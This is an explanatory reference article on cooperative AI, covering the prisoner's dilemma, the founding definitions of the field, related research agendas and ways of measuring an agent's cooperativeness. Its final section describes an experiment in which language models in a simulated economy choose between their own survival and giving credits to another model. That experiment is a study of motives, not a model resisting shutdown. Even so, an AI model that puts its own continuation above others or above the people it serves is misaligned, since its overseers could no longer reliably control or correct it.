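# What "cooperative AI" means: definitions, boundaries and measurement

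## What is a cooperation problem?

A cooperation problem is a situation in which a group of agents could all gain by changing what they do together, but do not easily manage it. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a driver, a company, a government or a piece of software. Researchers in cooperative AI study these problems to find out how AI systems, people and organisations can reach outcomes that leave them jointly better off when their interests only partly coincide. The field got its name in 2020, and its founding text is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020).

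One example from the same paper is a driver who needs to cross several busy lanes. A driver in the next lane would leave a gap if the first driver kept crossing rather than staying in front. Both would accept that deal, but they have no obvious way to agree on it from inside their cars. Dafoe and colleagues also count pandemic preparedness as a cooperation problem. Countries would gain from pooling medical supplies and sharing data on outbreaks, but in a crisis each comes under heavy pressure to back out. The concept excludes cases in which a group could not have ended up with a worse outcome, because the group then had no opportunity to cooperate.

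### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small example can illustrate most of the terms a reader needs. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red caps better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue caps better. Each would most like to have both caps, and would rather have either cap than none. Without knowing what the other will do, each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it.

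The story comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. It has the same structure as a more famous story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In that story, to "cooperate" means to cooperate with the accomplice by staying silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

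Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built a game out of three things: a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy is a course of action open to a player. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for that player, and the payoff function assigns one to every combination of strategies. Handing over the cap counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting. With Bill's payoff first, the game looks like this:

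| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bill defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two caps are worth 5 to a player, the cap they wanted is worth 3, the cap they already had is worth 1, and no cap is worth 0.

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by handing over his and 5 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing over his and 1 by keeping it. He should therefore defect, meaning keep his cap, whatever she does. Game theorists say that defecting dominates handing it over. Rose faces the same payoffs, so she keeps her cap too. They get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both handing over their caps.

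This argument doesn't require Bill to guess what Rose will do or know what she wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs. Better information about the other player therefore doesn't help here, though it does in many other situations.

The outcome in which both defect is a Nash equilibrium: a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. In symbols, write *s* for a combination of strategies and *p*ᵢ for the payoff of player *i*. Then *s* is an equilibrium if

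*p*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *p*ᵢ(*s*; *r*ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ,

where (*s*; *r*ᵢ) is the same combination with only player *i*'s strategy replaced. It is easy to test the four cells. If both cooperate, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting as well. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. So the game has one equilibrium, and it is the outcome that both players like less than mutual cooperation. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their strategies. He did not prove that equilibria are good for anybody.

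A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement. Moving from 5, 0 to 3, 3 is not, because the lone defector loses 2. To prefer 3, 3 to 5, 0, one has to specify a measure of joint welfare, meaning how well the parties do taken together. The simplest measure is the sum of the payoffs, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects and 2 when both do. Other measures can rank the outcomes differently. Using the sum assumes that a point for Bill is worth the same as a point for Rose. The dilemma itself does not depend on that assumption, because the argument compares each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs.

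The players in the example need not be greedy, because payoffs can stand for any goals. Two relief organisations, each devoted entirely to its own patients, could face the same table. The players are trapped because they care about different things.

### Ways out, and a trap in the vocabulary

A player who can make a binding promise can change the game. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a conditional commitment, in which Bill binds himself to cooperate if, and only if, Rose does. Rose can no longer get 5 by defecting while Bill cooperates. She now gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates, and Bill does better than he would have without the promise.

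Repetition can also make cooperation possible. Dafoe and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium when the players meet once, but has some when they meet repeatedly with no fixed end. Using the payoffs in this table, suppose that after every round there is a probability *q* of another, and that Rose cooperates until Bill first defects and then always defects. If Bill always cooperates, he expects 3/(1 − *q*) in total. If he defects at once, he gets 5 now and at best 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperating is at least as good for Bill whenever *q* is one half or more. Cooperation still isn't certain, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game goes on.

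The word "cooperative" can be confusing here, because cooperative game theory, an old branch of mathematics, is not the theory of cooperative AI. Nash called a game cooperative if the players can communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces, and non-cooperative if each player acts independently. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses nearly the same definition, calling a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements about their strategies or about how to share the payoffs. The distinction depends on whether agreements can be enforced, not on whether the players behave cooperatively. Players in a non-cooperative game may still cooperate, as Bill and Rose might over many rounds.

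If Bill and Rose had an umpire, their problem would mostly disappear. They would sign an agreement to swap caps, and the umpire would see that they did. They would still have to decide how to share the gain. Together they can secure 6, while either of them alone can be sure of 1 by defecting, so if payoffs can pass between them there is a surplus of 4 to divide. Cooperative game theory is largely about which coalitions will form and how their members should split what they gain. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes, to simplify the analysis, that some method for making agreements binding exists. For cooperative AI, that assumption would skip the hard part, since drivers in traffic and governments in a pandemic often have no umpire. So the games in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* are mostly non-cooperative in the technical sense.

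### From common interest to conflict

Dafoe and colleagues divide the range from complete agreement to complete opposition of interests into three parts. Whatever raises one party's payoff raises everyone's under pure common interest, but lowers the other party's under pure conflict. Mixed-motive settings, such as the prisoner's dilemma, lie between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

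One can get all three from Bill and Rose without touching the caps, just by changing what the two of them care about:

| What each player cares about | Both cooperate | Only Bill defects | Only Rose defects | Both defect | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total for both | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | Pure common interest |
| Own payoff | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | Mixed motives |
| Own lead over the other | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 | Pure conflict |

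In the top row, the players always agree about which outcome is better, and cooperating is now the dominant strategy. In the bottom row, every gain for Bill is an equal loss for Rose. Mutual cooperation is worth no more to them than mutual defection, and no cell is a Pareto improvement on any other. Cooperation is impossible under pure conflict because no outcome is better for both players than another. Chess between two players who care only about winning is an example of pure conflict.

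The middle row contains both relationships. Bill and Rose both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, but they disagree about whether 5, 0 is better than 0, 5. A mixed-motive setting is a social dilemma if each party does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Some other mixed-motive games, such as the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, have several equilibria, and the difficulty is settling on one.

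Very little of the range is pure conflict, according to a count that Dafoe and colleagues report. The count covers games with two players and two actions each, and considers only the order in which each player ranks the four possible outcomes, without ties. Each player has 4! = 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games, as *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) sets out. Many of these differ only in which action comes first in the table. Counting such duplicates once leaves 144 games, and in the overwhelming majority of them the players have some common interest.

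For each ranking Bill might have, exactly one ranking for Rose reverses it, so 24 of the 576 games are pure conflict, or 6 of the 144. By the same reasoning, another 6 of the 144 are pure common interest, and the remaining 132 are mixed. Pure conflict is even rarer with more players, because when there are three, two of them can usually gain by cooperating, even if only against the third.

The count does not show that cooperation problems are everywhere. A game counts as mixed if the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and another pair in opposite ways, and in many mixed games the players' selfish choices lead to a good result. Only one of the 144 games is a prisoner's dilemma, because the conditions that create the dilemma completely fix both players' rankings. The catalogue also lists possible games, without measuring how often people meet each kind. Dafoe and colleagues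 say they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world too, but the catalogue cannot show whether they are right.

### AI agents and their principals

"Agent" also has a narrower meaning in law and economics: someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) traces how the word kept this core meaning as it passed into computer science, where a software agent is an autonomous system that performs tasks for a user. Both meanings matter for cooperative AI because an AI agent makes choices, so it can be a player in a game, and it usually makes them for somebody else.

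Many current AI agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model needs other software to act on anything. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this software as a coordinating wrapper. The wrapper accepts a user's request and sends the model a written description of the desired outcome and the available tools, which might include a calendar or a payment service. The model returns text with instructions for using the tools. The wrapper then has to accept those instructions and activate the tools. Once the results come back, the cycle can start again.

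An AI agent helping a user with a spreadsheet works with one person and some tools towards a shared goal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have designed most of their training methods and tests for this two-party setting, while companies have begun to ship agents that deal with outsiders. Its examples include Pine AI, which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its users, and 11x.ai, which does sales outreach. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) calls such an agent a delegate, meaning that its principal has entrusted it with preferences and authorised it to take actions that have consequences. The other party has different preferences, and quite possibly a delegate too.

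Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace that the AI company ran for a week in December 2025. Its Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of employees in the San Francisco office, who afterwards brought in the goods and exchanged them. The agents closed 186 deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports 69 participants, each with a budget of $100. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, agents represented both the buyer and the seller in every transaction, and the interviews beforehand covered the lowest price each seller would accept.

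An office sale among colleagues is low-stakes, but it has the structure of a cooperation problem. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a seller would accept as little as $50 for a snowboard and a buyer would pay up to $80. Both do better at any price in between than with no sale, but every extra dollar on the price passes from the buyer to the seller. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, even though the same family of models is bargaining on both sides, because the mixed motives come from the principals. If several agents all worked for one principal with one goal, their interests would be almost entirely shared.

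The problem remains even when agents are perfectly loyal. If two software agents represented Bill and Rose, each treating its principal's payoffs as its own, they would follow the argument about the caps, keep both caps and earn 1 each for their principals. An obliging agent could do worse. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that transparency, agreeableness and eagerness to reach consensus, all useful in a general assistant, make an agent predictable and exploitable when it represents someone against another party. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent risks getting 0 for its principal while the other side gets 5.

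## How was cooperative AI defined when the field was named?

Researchers studied cooperation among computer programs for decades before anyone called the subject cooperative AI, first as distributed AI and later as multi-agent systems. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* that the programs in early distributed systems all had the same utility function, a numerical measure of what they were trying to achieve. Programs with such pure common interest can still get in each other's way, but none gains by letting the others down.

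Some researchers were already looking at agents with separate goals. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin published a book on negotiation between computers in 1994. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that work on cooperating agents should include mixed motives as well as pure common interest. She sorted the existing research by how far the agents' interests agreed, how many agents there were and of what kind, whether they could build institutions, and what resources they needed to communicate and compute. In 2005, Panait and Luke's review of machine learning among cooperating agents still dealt mostly with pure common interest.

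The problem was familiar by 2020. The name "cooperative AI" was new, and so was the claim that work on the problem should form a field.

### The founding words

A group planning a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, began sending a statement about "Cooperative AI" to possible co-organisers on 4 June 2020 and published it on 1 September. The paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written by some of the same people, followed in December. Its opening lines come almost unchanged from the workshop statement, which describes problems of cooperation as ones "in which agents seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". A page later, the introduction describes them differently, as problems in which agents have "opportunities to improve their joint welfare" but cannot easily take them.

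The two wordings classify some cases differently. Bill and Rose may never look for a deal, because each works out that keeping the cap is the better choice. They aren't seeking anything jointly, so it is doubtful that they have a cooperation problem under the first wording. They clearly have one under the second, because they missed an available swap. The second wording is more useful for a research field, since the worst failures may well be those in which nobody tries to cooperate.

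"Jointly improve their welfare" also suggests that each party gains, while "improve their joint welfare" could mean only that the total goes up. The move from 5, 0 to 3, 3 improves their joint welfare if one adds the payoffs, but they have not jointly improved their welfare, because Bill loses. Dafoe and colleagues call the problem "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. That is true of Pareto improvements, but for other changes the answer depends on how one combines the payoffs, which neither wording specifies.

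The paper defines cooperative AI by the problem it addresses, as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The first of its three strands is building agents with the abilities that cooperation requires, such as a self-driving car that can work out what another driver wants and let that driver in. The second is building tools that help others cooperate, such as translation software, reputation systems and methods for group decisions. The third is research for insight, for example into social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

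The second and third strands extend cooperative AI beyond AI systems that themselves cooperate. The 2020 definition includes a translation program that lets two traders without a common language strike a deal, because it helps them to a gain they would otherwise have missed. The program is not a party to the deal and has no stake in it. A theorem about voting could also belong to the field, even though a theorem has no behavior.

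### Too much chess

Dafoe and colleagues thought their own part of AI had focused on the wrong problems. Most of them came from deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The celebrated multiplayer results in those fields were in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict and so give a program no practice in cooperating.

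To check this impression, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent topics into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then counted how often each discipline cited each kind. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflict alone, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

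The gap is at least fivefold against economics, but the method is crude, and the paper itself calls the keywords a rough proxy. A paper on trust between negotiators might mention chess in passing, and a program that beats a world champion will be cited because it is famous, including by people working on something else. Even in machine learning, some 85–90% of the multi-agent citations went to work outside the conflict category. The count is therefore better evidence of a difference between disciplines than of the paper's stronger claim that machine learning had "focused heavily" on conflict, which rests more on the list of famous games.

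Researchers also had a good reason to focus on games of pure conflict. In a two-player game of this kind, a player can fairly quickly compute a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. Mixed-motive games have no equally convenient solution. The work on pure conflict also helped with mixed-motive settings, where a learning method developed for poker later improved results. By 2020 researchers were gradually moving, without prompting, from pure conflict towards games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, in which the players win or lose together. This shift still left out most of the games between pure conflict and fully shared interests, where problems of trust and broken promises arise.

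### A precise scope, or a bet?

In the paper's introduction, Dafoe and colleagues recommend giving cooperative AI a "technically precise, problem-defined scope". They warn that the term may otherwise become an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that includes aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They later concede that their scope "may seem overly expansive". It covers cooperation between machines, between people, and between people and machines, and it draws on multi-agent research, the design of markets and voting rules, translation and office software. The abstract lists alignment among the areas that the field integrates, but the section on scope places the central problem of alignment largely outside the field.

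They describe a field as a bet about where productive conversations lie, rather than as a set of topics. Calling biology applied chemistry, they say, tells one little. Cooperative AI is a bet that certain conversations would be worth having but aren't happening. They give three reasons for their absence: the separate lines of research have no common goal to guide them, they share no theory or vocabulary for passing on results, and nobody is deliberately bringing the communities together, including those outside AI.

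This is a reasonable defence of starting a field. It gives economists, biologists and machine learning researchers a reason to work together, and it rules out the lazy reading of cooperative AI as an umbrella term for everything they already do. It also directs the field away from chess and towards social dilemmas.

The definition lacks the precision requested in the introduction. The paper defines a cooperation *problem* with some care. Given the caps, the players and a way of adding up gains, one can say whether a missed gain exists. The boundary of the *research* field is less clear, because almost any useful software, including email, helps somebody cooperate. If the field is a conversation, work belongs to it when the people doing the work take part in that conversation. An engineer who improves a translation program for a travel company is outside the field, while a colleague who studies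 how the same program changes bargaining between strangers is inside it. Academic fields often work this way in practice, but this criterion describes researchers and isn't technically precise. If the field is also a bet, the section on scope offers no way to tell when the bet has been lost.

Dafoe and colleagues considered labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction", but objected that these don't convey the social purpose of the research. They wanted an aspirational name, as "artificial intelligence" once was. Such a name attracts people who share the aspiration but have different ideas of what it covers.

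### Other statements of 2020 and 2021

Several other groups were writing about similar topics at the time, but their statements only overlap with the founding paper and don't define the same subject.

The paper with the closest title is by Bertino and colleagues, written for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that brings American computer scientists together to propose research priorities. The paper calls for a federally funded programme on "AI and Cooperation". It does not try to define cooperation, which it says "can mean many different things". It mostly discusses people working with AI systems, often with the person ultimately in control.

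Bertino and colleagues give two examples that are hard to fit into a definition based on joint welfare. The first is a robot with separate programs for its arm and leg, which they suggest treating as a cooperative AI system. The arm and the leg have no welfare of their own to improve, so under the founding definition this is at best a limiting case of common interest. The second is a person who eats a candy bar today and thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow. An AI system that learns from behaviour will help the person get the candy bar, and Bertino and colleagues ask whether cooperating with the person should mean that. Dafoe and colleagues take each party's basic preferences as given, so under their definition someone has to answer this question before cooperative AI can begin.

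*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) starts from a much narrower concern, human extinction. It classifies cases in which people delegate tasks to AI systems by the number of humans, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person or well-organised institution relies on one system. In multi/multi delegation, several people or institutions rely on several systems. Most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with the single/single case, which Critch and Krueger argue won't last. They call this claim the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, they argue, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about its use, buyers will want copies, and rival laboratories will try to reproduce it.

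Whether researchers must prepare for multi/multi delegation in advance is debatable, and Critch and Krueger present both sides. An optimist could argue that people have coordinated on technology before, agreeing the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist could point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading programs of competing firms interacted and disrupted the stock market. Critch and Krueger don't predict which pattern AI will follow, but they conclude that it is wise, as a precaution, to work on the technical problems before society needs the solutions.

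ARCHES, however, classifies delegation by the number of parties, not by whether their interests conflict. Two friends who want the same thing from two AI assistants are a case of multi/multi delegation, even though their interests don't conflict. Two governments that hoard medical supplies have a cooperation problem even if neither has delegated anything to a machine, and Dafoe and colleagues would want AI tools to help them. The ARCHES and cooperative AI agendas overlap where several parties who want different things delegate to several systems. Dafoe and colleagues say only that the ARCHES agenda emphasises cooperation "in part".

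*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focuses on the losses from conflict. It aims to keep transformative AI systems, meaning those that change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, out of conflict with each other. In a later post, the Center says its motive is to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale. The agenda lists several reasons capable agents might fight even when both would prefer a settlement. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, be unable to make a believable promise, mistake an innocent action for an attack, or commit themselves to incompatible demands. All of these could happen between systems that serve their principals faithfully.

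In one proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent that expects threats could adopt an extra goal that doesn't really matter, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, in the hope that anyone who threatens it will threaten to press the button. If both sides then treat the button as they would have treated the real target, carrying out the threat does little damage. The two parties remain opponents rather than teammates, but the proposal still fits the founding definition, which covers avoiding joint losses as well as pursuing joint gains. The Center argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than also securing everything else people want from cooperative AI, though it gives reasons to doubt this too.

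In May 2021, *Nature* published the commentary *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. Four of its six authors, Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, had also written the December paper. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need for cooperative AI* (2021), they called for a science that prioritises "cooperative intelligence", an ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action. They thought this ability was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Rohin Shah, summarising the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, contrasts this with the usual aim of building autonomous systems, which typically involves an environment with nobody else in it.

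The emphasis here has shifted from a kind of problem to a kind of ability, although tools and institutions are still mentioned. "Mutually beneficial" is also stricter than "joint welfare", since it requires both sides to gain. According to the university, the commentary looks forward to AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values". Less than five months earlier, the founding paper had aimed to distinguish cooperative AI from other ideas, including aligned AI.

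### From a paper to a foundation

The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the paper by Dafoe and colleagues led to the foundation's creation. The foundation's later website attributes a commitment of the same size to Macroscopic Ventures. The site lists Dafoe, Graepel and Clifton, who works for Macroscopic Ventures, among the trustees, so two of the 2020 agendas are now represented on the board.

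The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all" (originally "all humanity"). The foundation defines cooperative intelligence as whatever skills help to bring about cooperation among people, machines or organisations, but acknowledges that "further research is required to fully conceptualise and define these skills". This leaves the mission's central term open, although the founding paper had warned against leaving the scope vague.

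The standard for judging cooperation also changed. The foundation describes cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. Sellers who agree to keep prices high improve their joint welfare at their customers' expense. Under the 2020 definition, this is cooperation, and the harm to others is a known danger of the field. A test of social welfare would also count the customers' welfare.

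Other descriptions were in circulation by then. The *Cooperative AI* topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes cooperative AI as a subfield of AI that aims to make AI systems better at bringing about cooperation between humans, machines and institutions. It adds that the subfield can be seen as part of AI safety, aimed at risks from failures of cooperation. The founding paper recommended adding cooperation to a list of research aims on which safety was a separate item.

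In *Cooperative AI*, Cecilia Tilli (2024), who had then worked at the foundation for almost a year, described her confusion as a newcomer. While preparing for her job interview, she had listed the descriptions of cooperative AI she came across, and was frustrated that they didn't make clear what it is and is not. One of them, "conducting AI research for insight relevant to problems of cooperation", is the founding paper's own wording for its third strand. So at least some of the confusion came from people seeing one strand on its own and taking it for a definition of the whole field.

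Tilli once put the confusion down to a failure of understanding. She now writes that the field is so new that the people working in it don't agree on a single definition and are still discussing its boundaries. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (2025) treats unsettled meaning as a problem for multi-agent systems generally, because it affects how people interpret and morally judge what the agents do.

In 2024, Tilli preferred to explain cooperative AI as aiming at good outcomes in a "messy world", one with many powerful AI systems, many groups of people and values that sometimes contradict each other. This explanation is easy to grasp but very broad, and it leaves out joint welfare and the missed opportunity. In a later comment under the post, Tilli says that she would now put more emphasis on mixed-motive settings. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers,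 also names these settings as a focus of the field, which Kraus had asked for in 1997.

Her comment was a reply to a reader who wondered whether work on the welfare of AI systems could count as cooperative AI. She answered that it would not count as a whole. She said that cooperation between biological and digital minds would count, especially where there are many of both and their motives are mixed, but that one human dealing with one AI system is a special case and less central.

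## What makes an individual AI system cooperative?

Cooperation problems involve several agents, but developers build agents one at a time, so they need a way to tell whether an agent is cooperative before they know which others it will meet. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers, calls settling on a formal definition "tricky". Researchers have considered an agent's skills, results, motives and intentions, and these criteria can identify different agents as the most cooperative.

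### Skills

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding concerns other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities. Communication includes building a shared language and overcoming mistrust. Commitment means binding oneself to a deal even though one would later gain by breaking it. Institutions are social structures that support cooperation, from informal norms to legal systems.

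A single agent can be good at understanding others, but it can't be an institution such as a legal system. At most, it can be good at recognising norms, following them or proposing new ones. The foundation's course therefore recommends the chapter on capabilities such as understanding others to students interested in individual skills, and tells them to skip the part on institutions.

Even commitment is only partly an individual skill, because Bill's promise to Rose needs something to make it binding. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) lists commitment devices, reputation systems and means of communication among the conditions that make cooperation easier. It adds that similar agents may need little explicit communication if they can predict each other well enough. An agent that seems to communicate poorly with unfamiliar agents might therefore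 still cooperate well with copies of itself.

Some abilities belong only to a group. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) introduces the term "coop-can" for them. A group coop-can reach a goal if each member has a strategy and the strategies together achieve the goal. In the paper's example, Joan and Fred arrange to meet at a chess tournament at noon. Each can get there alone, but they can meet only if both go.

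A list of skills also doesn't show how an agent will use them. For example, the ability to make a commitment believable can help with coercion as well as cooperation, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes in describing one of its grants.

### Results in many settings

Tilli found one definition of cooperative intelligence the most useful of those in circulation in 2024. It defines cooperative intelligence as agents' ability to "achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare" across many different settings and partners. The measure is therefore the outcomes an agent brings about, and the definition closely resembles an older one of intelligence in general.

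Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, *μ*, responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The agent always tries to collect reward, so changing what earns the reward changes its task.

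*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that no single environment dominates the score. The set *E* contains all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. Because there are infinitely many, they can't all have equal weight. Each environment's weight halves with every extra bit in *K*(*μ*), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count more, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

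Under this formula, a system scores higher if it does well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its Υ is very low. A basic program that records which actions have worked well after which observations has a higher Υ, though it would lose to Deep Blue at chess.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also criticises the score for depending on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length, and for heavily favouring agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score.

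A more basic difficulty for cooperation is that the formula includes other agents only as part of the environment, and their rewards don't count.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, separate the other agents from the environment. They define competitive social intelligence as the capability to obtain the best performance where other agents compete for the same rewards. Cooperative social intelligence is the same capability where other agents share the same rewards. Leaving aside an average over the different roles an agent can play, their general formula is

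Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) Σ *w*(*l*) × *R*(*π*, *μ*, *l*),

where the outer sum runs over environments and the inner one over line-ups of partners, *l*. *R* is the average reward that the agent can expect in that environment with that line-up. The tester chooses the weights *w*, and so decides which environments and partners matter. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accordingly call social intelligence a relative property. They also distinguish it from being sociable: a generous, extroverted agent that performs poorly is not socially intelligent in their sense.

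In Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's framework, "share the same rewards" is a strict condition. Members of a team, such as the players on one side in robot football, receive identical rewards at every step. Bill and Rose don't have this pure common interest because their payoffs differ. The framework also allows for environments that call for both competition and cooperation, but the score counts only the tested agent's rewards, so in the prisoner's dilemma an agent could raise its score by exploiting a trusting partner.

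Tilli's reference to social welfare is meant to exclude this sort of success. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) also start from Legg and Hutter and add a wide range of co-players, but they exclude such success by restricting the goals to mutual gains. An agent therefore does well only by finding and using opportunities that also benefit others.

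### Three agents, five rounds

A small tournament shows how much an agent's rating depends on the choice of score and partners. One agent always cooperates, another always defects, and a third, the copier, cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. Each plays five rounds of Bill and Rose's game against every type, including its own. In each pairing, the agent's own payoff comes first and its partner's second. The example and its arithmetic are this reference's own.

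| Agent | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against copier | Own total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15, 15 | 0, 25 | 15, 15 | 30 | 85 |
| Always defect | 25, 0 | 5, 5 | 9, 4 | 39 | 48 |
| Copier | 15, 15 | 4, 9 | 15, 15 | 34 | 73 |

The defector has the highest individual payoff because it takes 25 points from the always-cooperator. The always-cooperator has the highest joint payoff, 85 points, although 25 of those points go to a defector that gives nothing back. The copier comes second on both measures.

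If the always-cooperating partner leaves the tournament, the agents' own payoffs fall to 15 for the always-cooperator, 14 for the defector and 19 for the copier. The defector goes from first to last, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If *c*, *d* and *t* are the shares of always-cooperators, defectors and copiers among the partners, the copier earns more than the defector whenever 6*t* is greater than 10*c* + *d*. Choosing these shares amounts to choosing the weights on partners in the 2014 formula. The foundation's course uses *The Evolution of Trust*, an interactive game by Nicky Case in which the copier is called "Copycat", to teach students that the success of some designs depends heavily on their environment. Students must then decide whether Copycat's properties are good for cooperative agents in general.

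Tilli's definition requires both success and social welfare but doesn't specify how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Suppose an agent's score is its own total plus *k* times the joint total, with all three partners back in the tournament. The defector wins if *k* is below 0.2, the copier if *k* is between 0.2 and one third, and the always-cooperator if *k* is higher. Alternatively, one could multiply the two payoffs in each pairing and add up the products. The copier then wins with 486, against 450 for the always-cooperator and 61 for the defector, because the always-cooperator's payoff of 0 against the defector makes the product for that pairing 0. The definition doesn't specify which score to use, so it doesn't determine which agent is most cooperative, even among these three very simple ones.

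### Motives

An agent's results also don't show why it cooperates. Perrault and Wilder distinguish a terminal preference for helping, which means valuing another's success in itself, from instrumental reasons such as hoping for help in return. This distinction matters for predicting how the agent will act in other situations. An agent that helps its copies out of terminal concern for the group should keep helping when a copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that helps them because they share its goals should stop once their interests diverge.

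To tell these motives apart, Perrault and Wilder put three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, into a fictitious economy. Each running copy of a model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good. In one round, the model has 9 credits and another model has 20. The first model can take a job that pays 1 credit, just enough to survive, or choose a package that pays it nothing and gives the other model 100.

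The researchers varied whether they described a model's partner as its own "continuation", a "fork" of it, a different model with similar goals, or a model that spends its spare credits on video games. They also varied whether future partners would see the model's choices. If a model becomes more generous when its choices are public, reputation is a likely reason, since its current partner is the same.

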